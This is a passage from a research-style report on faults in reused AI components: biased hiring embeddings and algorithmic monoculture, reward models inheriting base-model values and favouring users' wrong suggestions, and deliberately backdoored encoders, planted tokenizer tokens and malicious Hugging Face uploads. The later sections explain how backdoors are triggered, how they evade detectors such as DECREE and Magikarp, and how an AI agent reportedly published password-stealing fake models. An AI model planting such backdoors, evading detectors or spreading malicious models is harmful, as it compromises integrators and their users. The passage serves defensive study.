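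Since 2024, researchers have again found uneven selection in other embedding models, but not a consistent preference for White men. Results from chat models are not conclusive evidence about embedding models, because chat models are trained differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 chat models, and GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one that favoured White names and the only one that significantly favoured men.

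### From simulated rankings to real decisions

These experiments show that a component can produce a biased ranking under test conditions, but not that any named employer discriminated. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan's later summary for general readers, calls their work a simulation. Wilson told the University of Washington that researchers can only approximate real systems because many are proprietary.

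A real product may use a different model, hide names, add rules about qualifications or select a larger share of applicants. Recruiters may also look beyond the shortlist. Any of these differences could make a real system fairer or less fair than the simulation. The experiments are therefore not evidence about the software of Workday, which faces a lawsuit over its screening tools.

Evidence from real systems is rare. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. The pymetrics models score applicants on how they play online games, so the data contain no résumé rankings. Overall, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, a ratio of about 0.90. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

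Results for individual positions were worse. In 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data, Black applicants were selected at less than 0.8 times the rate of the most selected group, and the difference was significant. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. A component maker that tests its model only on data pooled across many customers may therefore miss a problem at some of them.

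### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or component. Suppose ten employers each reject 20 per cent of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular person is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use an identical ranking and cut-off, the chance is 20 per cent. Applicants average two rejections each in both cases, but with the shared ranking one in five gets ten rejections and the rest get none.

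Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers can be worse off when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces and nothing unexpected happens. They mention the fear that a shared algorithm could lock people out of a market, but their main argument is about the quality of hiring.

In a simplified example, two companies each hire one person from a pool with one outstanding candidate. The shared software spots that candidate 70 per cent of the time, and each company's own reviewer does so 50 per cent of the time. The software and the two reviewers err independently, and anyone they miss ends up far down the list. A coin toss decides which company chooses first. The table gives a company's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

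| | Other company uses the software | Other company uses its own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses the software | 35% | 52.5% |
| Company uses its own reviewer | 32.5% | 37.5% |

The software is the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. But if both companies choose it, each has a 35 per cent chance, compared with 37.5 per cent if neither does. When the software misses the candidate, both companies miss them, whereas a second reviewer might have corrected the first one's mistake.

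Other researchers think that the overall harm may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in a related model of a hiring market and finds no sign of a grave risk there, but leaves open whether this holds in other models. Applicants as a group may even benefit. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a market in which each company hires one person and each person takes one job. When all companies used the same model, the people who got jobs tended to get ones they liked more, because favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending many applications also gave less of an advantage. Someone who applied to 30 companies was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when companies ranked applicants at random.

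### How often the same people lose

Outcome homogenization is the extent to which the same people or groups get bad results from every decision-maker. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether shared components cause it. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, and the effect was usually stronger for individuals than for groups. Sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results, and how developers adapted the model made a significant difference. The three models built on Mistral-7B fit this pattern, since they often favor different groups despite their shared base.

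In the pymetrics data, 4 per cent of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them. The models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications on average. If rejections were independent and all occurred at that rate, only about 0.016 per cent of these applicants would be rejected from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues compared more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more repeated rejection than independence would predict. One reason is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for later applications.

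For contrast, Bommasani and colleagues examined a field experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejection in that experiment closely matched the rate expected if employers decided independently. But Kline's team had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, and Bommasani's team treated different résumés as one applicant if they shared a name and certain other details. Real applicants differ in ability, and separate human recruiters would often agree about a weak one. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much of the repeated rejection comes from using a single vendor.

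Employers can also make correlated decisions when they use different models. Kim and colleagues compared 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, while random guessing would give 33 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

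The researchers then had 20 language models rank 60 real résumés, with each employer interviewing the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so the 20 per cent figure does not measure wrongful exclusion.

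Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to separate agreement about merit from shared bias. They asked ten language models to choose between two applicants, changing one applicant's apparent race, gender and age. They then compared each base model with the version its maker had trained further. At least nine of the ten base models rejected the same applicant in 5.6 per cent of cases, compared with 17.3 per cent for the further-trained versions. If each model had independently rejected half of the applicants, the figure would have been about 1.1 per cent.

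Most of the increase appears to come from agreement about qualifications, because the further-trained models paid more attention to skills and job history. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. The further-trained models shut out 20.1 per cent of applicants over 40, compared with 14.5 per cent of younger ones. Adapting a base model does not necessarily make products more varied, since developers who use similar data and methods can end up with similar models. Bone and colleagues suggest that companies use their own training data instead of common public datasets.

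### Why real employers fall between the extremes

None of these measurements comes from employers that share an embedding model for résumés, but how such a model works gives some idea of what to expect. A résumé's score depends on the job description, so two employers that use the same model with different job descriptions will get different rankings. Whether an applicant is shortlisted also depends on who else applied and where the employer sets the cut-off. Employers may fine-tune the model, combine its score with other tests or let recruiters overrule it. The instability that Seshadri and colleagues found may even reduce repeated rejection, because an irrelevant change in formatting can give the same person a different result.

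Other factors make employers' decisions more alike. Employers often want the same qualifications, buy from the same vendors and advertise similar jobs in similar words. Some share an entire model rather than just a component. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that served more than one company, although few people applied to two companies that used the same model.

Even one employer that decides independently greatly reduces an applicant's chance of being rejected by every employer. If nine of the ten employers in the earlier example share a ranking and the tenth decides independently, that chance falls from 20 to 4 per cent. If five share a ranking and the other five each decide independently, it falls to about 0.006 per cent.

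## Values that reward models inherit from their base models

A base model's faults can reach a chat assistant through the reward model, even though the reward model, unlike the embedding model in the hiring tool, is used only during training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, showed that differences in values pass from base models to reward models, the first step of this route. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals, such as "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

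### From preference pairs to scores

A language model's last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. To make a reward model, a developer typically replaces that layer with one that outputs a single number, then trains the network on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a question, an answer that a person or another model chose, and an answer they rejected. The other layers start training with the base model's weights.

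Training fits the scores to the 1952 Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is an answer's score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss for each pair, which is −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

Suppose a job applicant asks when the company will reply. Answer A gives a date, answer B says "soon", and the person comparing them chooses A. If the reward model initially scores A at 0.2 and B at 1.2, the formula gives a 27 per cent chance that a person would choose A, and the loss is about 1.31. Training then raises A's score relative to B's. At scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the probability is 73 per cent and the loss is about 0.31.

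The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the same question would leave the probabilities unchanged, so preference pairs cannot determine the overall level of the scores. They also leave other things undetermined. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, however much of it a developer collects. Thousands of pairs about recruitment would do very little to determine whether "freedom" should score higher than "love". On such questions, a reward model may rely on associations it already had as a language model.

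### How the scores train an assistant

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which an assistant writes N answers and the software keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the assistant unchanged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses the scores to adjust the assistant's weights. A penalty keeps the assistant from moving too far from its starting point, since it might otherwise learn to give odd answers that score well without being good.

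Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for answer y to question x, p₁ the assistant's probability of giving that answer before training, and p₂ its probability afterwards. The ideal result is:

p₂(y | x) = p₁(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1. Suppose an assistant starts out three times as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and the reward model scores "freedom" one point higher. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of "freedom" against "love" by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The assistant is then about two and a half times as likely to answer "freedom" as "love".

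Real training only approximates this result, but the formula shows that a base model can affect an assistant in two ways. If the assistant and the reward model share a base model, that base model's leanings may be present in both p₁ and r. The penalty preserves the leanings in p₁, and the reward model's scores can reinforce them.

### Value words in ten reward models

Christian and colleagues used a method from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). The reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to a question. The first sign of a difference between models came from the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had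 trained both on the same preference data.

The 2026 study tested whether this was a general pattern. It used ten reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether reward models give better answers higher scores. Six were built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2 models, and their sizes ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, relationships with other people ("family", "friendship"). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The study used 54 questions, half of them different wordings of a question about the best thing and half about the worst.

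For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing. If the models had simply given certain words high scores, they would have ranked those words high in both cases.

The differences had effect sizes (d) of 0.40 to 0.43, so the two groups overlap a great deal. If the rankings followed two bell curves of equal width, a random ranking from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

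The Llama-based models favour agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models, since both kinds had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words. The highest-scoring tokens matter most for training, because training pushes an assistant towards the answers with the highest scores.

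The results for the five moral themes were less consistent. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. For the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher in both cases, so they may score those words higher in general rather than favor authority as a value.

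The ten models came from five developers, three of whom had made models of both kinds, so the developers' own methods are unlikely to explain the difference. However, ten related models are a small sample.

### The same difference in the base models

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should also appear in the language models they were built on. Christian and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same 54 questions and recorded the probability each gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. Llama ranked agency words higher for the best thing, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. These results held both for the versions that Meta and Google had trained to follow instructions and for the versions that had only been pretrained.

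The researchers then compared the two language models directly, using the training formula in reverse. The formula normally starts with a model and a reward and gives a new model. But if both models are known, it can be solved for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

r(x, y) = β · ln(p₂(y | x) / p₁(y | x)) + β · ln Z(x)

The last term depends only on the question, so it does not affect the order of the answers. The remaining terms give an implicit reward, meaning the scores that would turn model 1 into model 2 through training. The calculation works for almost any pair of models, even if the second was not trained from the first, as with Gemma and Llama. It shows which answers the second model is more likely to give than the first.

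Suppose Gemma assigns a probability of 0.60 to "love" and 0.05 to "freedom", while Llama assigns 0.30 and 0.40. With β set to 1 and the last term left out, the score is ln(0.30/0.60) ≈ −0.69 for "love" and ln(0.40/0.05) ≈ 2.08 for "freedom".

A practical problem is that very unlikely tokens can get extreme scores. A fragment of computer code with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama would score 6.9, well above "freedom", although neither model would ever give it as an answer. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

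weighted score = ½(p₁ + p₂) · ln(p₂ / p₁)

In the example, "freedom" now scores 0.47, "love" scores −0.31 and the code fragment scores almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The weighted score was one of the two measures, out of eight, that identified these words most reliably.

The researchers compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing ever" question. Of the more than 85,000 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. They repeated the comparison for every pairing of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21, so the difference is not limited to small models.

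The gap between the two words also grew with model size, with one exception. But the weighted score rises when a model puts more probability on a single answer. Larger models may answer this question more decisively, which would widen the gap even if their values were no further apart.

### Training on identical data

The published reward models differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference data and settings for both. The data came from Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, and from samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 training steps and used it to score the agency and communion words again.

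In the Skywork experiment, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. It levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy".

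More data reduced the final gap, and the source of the pairs made little difference. With roughly 100,000 pairs or more, the two models ended up close together. But every model went through its data twice, so one with 106,000 pairs also had about eight times as many training steps as one with 13,000. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate the effect of more varied data from that of longer training. The Skywork result suggests that longer training alone is not enough, since the gap there persisted through thousands of further steps.

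Two other results show that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. The researchers repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, which led to an even stronger preference for communion than Gemma did. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not narrow over 106,000 pairs of training on Skywork.

The second result comes from two published reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, which still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a method from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) that keeps the base model's text-producing layer and trains the network to preserve its ability to write. This may also preserve the base model's values, but that is a guess, because the two models differed from the researchers' own in their training data as well.

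In the 2024 paper, this method raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's average benchmark score from 84.7 to 87.0 with the same base model and data. It also performed much better with small datasets. A developer who chose a training method for accuracy alone could therefore end up with a reward model that retains more of the base model's values.

The reward models that the researchers trained themselves were all small and used adapters, which leave most of the original weights fixed. Full fine-tuning might override the base model with less data. Another limit is that the tests used one-word answers, such as naming the greatest thing in the world, which assistants rarely have to give. The earlier paper found similar patterns in answers of up to several tokens, but neither paper shows how these preferences affect the scores of ordinary paragraphs, such as advice about whether to accept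 a job far from one's family.

### Biases that come from the preference data

Other biases in reward models seem to come mainly from later training. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether a statement of identity changes how a reward model judges an answer. They trained reward models on questions and answers from Reddit, using readers' votes as preferences. Then they compared two copies of the same answer, one of which began with a sentence such as "I am a woman."

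A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal advice forum chose an answer containing "I am a woman" over the same answer without it 98.8 per cent of the time, and over the same answer with "I am a man" about 90 per cent of the time. Adding "I am a woman" to the worse of two different answers lowered the model's accuracy in picking the better one by up to 18 percentage points. "I am black" had a similar effect.

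To find the source of the bias, Kumar and colleagues asked the base models to choose between the same answers before any preference training. The models' preferences differed. For example, Flan-T5-Large preferred "I am white" to "I am hispanic", and Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, all the reward models had similar preferences, so the researchers attribute the bias mostly to the data. Reward models trained on Anthropic's preference data, whose answers were machine-written, tended instead to favour answers with no statement of identity.

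This result is compatible with the findings on agency and communion. Reddit answers often contain personal details, and the votes may have taught every model to reward them. Ordinary preference pairs probably contain much less information about whether freedom is better than love, so the base model can have more influence on that preference. Studies of bias transfer in encoders are consistent with this, since fine-tuning changed a model's biases most when the training examples closely matched the task.

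Changing the training data can also reduce the problem. Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each training example, added randomly chosen identity statements to the answers and kept the original preferences. The resulting reward model was much less affected by the statements and lost almost no accuracy. Training with statements about gender also somewhat reduced the effect of statements about race.

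*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison of the base model's influence with that of later training. It measured how often reward models favoured a wrong answer because the user had suggested it, using only questions that each model otherwise got right.

| Reward model | Base model | Agreement with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Qwen3 8B | 23.7% |
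| Skywork-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% |
| DeBERTa | DeBERTa v3 large | 63.3% |

The first three models had the same preference training. Among them, changing the base model from Qwen to Llama at the same size made a difference of about 7 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had the same base model but different preference training, differed by more than 27 points. Preference training therefore appears to matter more than the base model for this bias, although the comparison includes only a few models.

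The same study found that reward models penalise expressions of doubt. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Attempts to remove a bias towards long answers had sometimes gone too far. An older reward model had this bias, while several newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent it, preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones.

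Dialect affects scores too. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 benchmark examples converted by software into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Every model was less accurate on the converted examples, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured revealing the number when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

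All 17 models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the question was in African American Language. An assistant trained on such scores could learn to steer these users away from their own way of writing.

Some of this effect may come from the conversion software, since reviewers rated part of its output as only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six reward models significantly favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured the African American one and two showed no clear preference. Those texts were mostly social media posts with no question attached, unlike what reward models normally score. Mire and colleagues suggest that a shortage of African American Language in preference data is part of the cause, but they did not test the influence of the base model.

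### From the reward model to the assistant

Christian and colleagues did not train any assistants with their reward models. The nearest evidence comes from *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Murthy, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two preference datasets, using two methods. One method used the reward model ArmoRM, and the other trained on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

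They then gave the assistants short stories about awkward situations. In one, a person has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The assistant chooses from replies such as "terrible" or "not amazing". A statistical model then estimates from these choices how much weight the assistant gives to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both.

The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Different preference data shifted the results, but Qwen still gave more weight to information than Llama did. Like the reward models, the assistants changed during training but still differed according to their base models. The experiment used only one reward model, ArmoRM, so it shows that an assistant's own base model matters but not what the reward model's base model contributes.

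A shared reward model may make different assistants more alike. A separate measure estimated the balance between honesty and kindness that the assistant aimed to project. Training with ArmoRM brought all four combinations of base model and dataset to a similar value, about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is purely informative. Without a reward model, Qwen went almost to 1 and Llama stayed lower. However, ArmoRM was trained partly on the same two datasets, and testing the idea would require a second reward model.

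Preferences in a reward model are weaker by the time they reach an assistant. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted an artificial preference in reward models and found that reinforcement learning weakened it but left a measurable trace in the trained models.

Developers also have a practical reason to choose a reward model and an assistant from the same family. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained one assistant, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 different reward models. It performed significantly worse on general tasks when the reward model had a different lineage, even if that reward model had a high benchmark score. Even reward models built on Meta's instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 counted as a mismatch, although Tulu also descends from Llama 3.1. Reward models with a different tokenizer from the assistant's are also harder to use, so the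 researchers left them out.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. This is sensible advice for performance, which is all they measured. But the same base model would then shape both the assistant and the scores that train it, so any leaning towards agency or communion could enter the assistant twice.

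Reward models can be corrected, but the correction can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama assistant with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the assistant also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The researchers attribute this to correlations between features such as length and confidence, so that when training can no longer raise the score through one feature, it does so through another.

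Tests on a fixed set of answers cannot detect this shift, because it appears only in the new answers the assistant learns to give. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, edits reward models and improves their average accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points. These gains alone don't show that an assistant trained with the edited models will be less biased. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference training and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating or strengthening another. They recommend testing each correction on at least two different starting models and measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user in the resulting answers.

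## Components tampered with before they are reused

The faults described so far were accidental, even where attackers could exploit them. OpenAI didn't intend CLIP to be easy to fool, and no developer intended a reward model to score "freedom" above "love". An attacker can also plant a fault in a component before integrators download it.

Accidental faults often show up in ordinary tests because nobody has tried to hide them. An attacker who plants a fault wants people to adopt the component, so they try to keep its test results normal. A component's maker may deserve criticism for missing an accidental fault, but if someone else alters the component and republishes it, the maker may be a victim as well.

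### How a backdoor survives in a product

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when a trigger is present. *BadEncoder* (2021), by Jinyuan Jia, Yupei Liu and Neil Gong, introduced the idea of planting one in a reusable image encoder. They altered public encoders so that ordinary images kept nearly the same embeddings, but any image with a white square in one corner got an embedding close to that of a picture the attacker had chosen.

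Let f be the original encoder and f′ the altered one. If x is an ordinary image, x* is the same image with the trigger, and t is the attacker's chosen picture, then:

f′(x) ≈ f(x)

f′(x*) ≈ f(t)

An integrator might freeze the tampered encoder f′ and train a classifier on top of it to recognise traffic signs. If the attacker's picture shows a priority sign, f′ produces the embedding of a priority sign when it sees a stop sign carrying the trigger. The classifier interprets that embedding correctly and so labels the stop sign as a priority sign. The integrator's data and training are sound, so checking them would not reveal the tampering.

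The table shows results, in per cent, for classifiers built on CLIP. The trained classifiers learned from labelled examples, unlike the zero-shot ones. The last column shows how often the classifiers assigned the attacker's label to images with the trigger.

| Classifier | Accuracy with original CLIP | Accuracy with altered CLIP | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, trained | 97.1 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
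| Traffic signs, trained | 82.4 | 82.1 | 99.3 |
| House numbers, trained | 70.6 | 70.3 | 99.99 |
| Objects, zero-shot | 94.6 | 92.8 | 99.96 |
| Traffic signs, zero-shot | 29.8 | 29.8 | 99.8 |
| House numbers, zero-shot | 11.7 | 11.2 | 100 |

The largest loss of accuracy was 1.8 percentage points, which an integrator could easily attribute to chance. The last row means little, because a classifier guessing among ten digits would do about as well. An encoder released by Google gave similar results, with success rates of at least 98.9 per cent.

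The finished product still had some influence on whether the attack worked. In one experiment with a smaller encoder, the classifier misread two of the three pictures the attacker tried as targets, and the attack succeeded less than 12 per cent of the time with those two. The researchers found a way around this problem.

They also tested several defences. Neural Cleanse, which searches a classifier for signs of a trigger, did not flag any of the three classifiers tested. A second detector was right 50 per cent of the time on classifiers and 52 per cent on encoders, about the same as guessing. The researchers suspect that it failed on the classifiers because the attack does not alter the classifiers' training.

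### A poisoned encoder in a chat assistant

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tested whether a backdoor also survives in systems that answer questions about images. They altered only the encoders of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Their trigger is a faint pattern that changes each colour value by at most 8/255. They counted an attack as successful if the system's caption included the main subject of the attacker's picture.

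The attack succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent of images across five datasets. LLaVA's scores on eight benchmarks fell by an average of only 1.4 points on ordinary images, but by an average of 77.6 per cent when the trigger was present. In one example, the photograph showed a red traffic light and the user asked whether it was safe to keep driving at the same speed. LLaVA answered yes and described a tree-lined road. The altered encoder worked equally well in a larger version of LLaVA without further changes.

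These figures also show how much a planted fault adds to CLIP's accidental weakness. Liu and Zhang looked for a single pattern of the same strength that would steer the unaltered encoders towards the chosen picture. The pattern worked on an average of 25 per cent of images with LLaVA and 2 per cent with MiniGPT-4.

Fine-tuning the encoder on 30,000 clean images did little to remove the backdoor, and the attack still succeeded about 94 per cent of the time. The clean images presumably never contained the trigger, so training on them would have had little effect on the encoder's response to it.

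DECREE, a detector made for encoders, looks for a small pattern that gives many different images similar embeddings. It scores the size of the smallest pattern it finds, and a score below 0.1 suggests a backdoor. Encoders altered with the *BadEncoder* method all scored below 0.1. Liu and Zhang's version of CLIP scored 0.220, almost the same as the clean encoder's 0.223. They designed their attack to avoid this kind of detection, so the result shows that attackers can evade a detector they know about, but a new detector might still catch them.

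### A token that is harmless until it moves

Some developers who change a model's tokenizer use a tool that estimates the new embeddings from another model. This is called tokenizer transplantation. The model that supplies the new tokens is the donor, and the one that receives them is the recipient.

The tool first describes a donor token's embedding, d, as a weighted mixture of the embeddings of tokens that both models share. It then applies the same weights to the recipient's embeddings of those shared tokens:

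d ≈ w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ

r = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ

Here d₁ to dₙ are the shared tokens' embeddings in the donor, r₁ to rₙ are their embeddings in the recipient, and r is the new embedding. The two models arrange their tokens differently, so a mixture that has almost no effect in the donor can have a strong effect in the recipient.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* that an attacker can exploit this difference. They added one token to a donor's vocabulary and left the rest of the donor unchanged. In 10 of the 20 pairs of small models they tested, the token appeared in at least half of the recipient's answers to at least one set of prompts, but in no more than 5 per cent of the donor's answers to any set. In one pair, it appeared in all of the recipient's answers to a set of mathematics problems and in none of the donor's.

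One donor, Gemma-2-2B, worked against 13 recipients from five model families, although each recipient needed its own planted token. In eight of the recipients, the token appeared in more than 99 per cent of answers on average. The attacker also chooses what text the token displays, such as an insult in the middle of a correct solution or a tag that secretly marks the model's output.

Testing the donor alone would miss this fault, because the donor behaves normally. The researchers report that donors kept their benchmark scores. One of their examples is weak evidence, because that donor scored 24 per cent on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25. However, its score for predicting ordinary text also didn't change. Land and Bartolo's scanner for undertrained tokens, Magikarp, missed the planted token in all 20 pairs. An attacker can give a planted token a more ordinary-looking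 embedding.

Later changes to the recipient model helped only partly. Fine-tuning suppressed the token mainly on prompts similar to the training data. When the fine-tuned models continued encyclopedia text, the token still appeared in more than 87 per cent of outputs. Merging the recipient with a clean model left the planted embedding in place.

An integrator who tests the recipient after the transplant has a good chance of finding the fault, because a visible token that appears in most answers is hard to overlook. Liu and colleagues describe checks that hold back or test each new embedding before the model goes into use. The attack also works only if the attacker knows which recipient to target and the integrator accepts the donor's extra tokens automatically, as a widely used tool does by default. Half of the 20 pairs did not meet the researchers' stricter threshold.

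### Incidents on a public model hub

Recent incidents on Hugging Face have mostly involved the files and software around a model. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, demonstrated one weakness. Software usually requests a Hugging Face model by author name and model name. If the author deletes their account, anyone can register the old author name and upload a different model under it.

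Some authors moved their models to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirected requests to the new address, so users noticed nothing. But if someone else registered the old account name, the redirect would stop and users would receive that person's model instead.

The researchers registered abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still listed. When they deployed the replacement models, they gained access to the computing environments that ran them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names anyone could claim. This was a demonstration, and the researchers report no criminal use of the method. After they told Google in February 2025, it began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared and blocking their deployment. They also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describe no change at either company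 and say the risk remains.

In autumn 2026, criminals disguised 31 repositories on Hugging Face as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2, according to a Russian news report on findings by the security company Pluto Security (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads and contained no model. It held a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's server, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access. The program ran only if the user had turned on "trust_remote_code", which lets code supplied by a model's author run during loading.

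Hugging Face's automated scanners missed the program because they looked for known malware and dangerous file types. Hugging Face removed the accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. The main wallet had received about $5,000. Pluto Security warns that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers, and the number of victims is unknown.

In late November, Düzgün (2026) reported a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a common format for running language models on personal computers. They had 2,428 downloads in total, so there may be fewer victims than the title states. The attackers had altered the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text the model reads, to add instructions that users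 couldn't see. Two of the files also contained a hidden program for controlling Windows computers.

Hugging Face blocked all five models, according to Dobler's *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (2026), but Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another distribution service. There were other malicious repositories too. Two days before the scan, the security company JFrog had found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day and that JFrog found no real victims.

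### Faults in software and faults in weights

Press reports describe all of these incidents as malicious models, but the trained weights were not the problem in any of the cases described in detail. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list tampered weights, unsafe model code and tokenizer manipulation as separate weaknesses. They need different remedies:

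| Where the fault is | Example | What it affects | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code supplied with a model | Fake Qwen2 repositories | The computer that loads it | Refuse the author's code, or inspect it first |
| Loading software | Flaws in Hugging Face's diffusers library | The computer that loads a malicious repository | Update the library |
| Chat template | Malicious GGUF models | The model's answers and actions | Replace the template and keep the weights |
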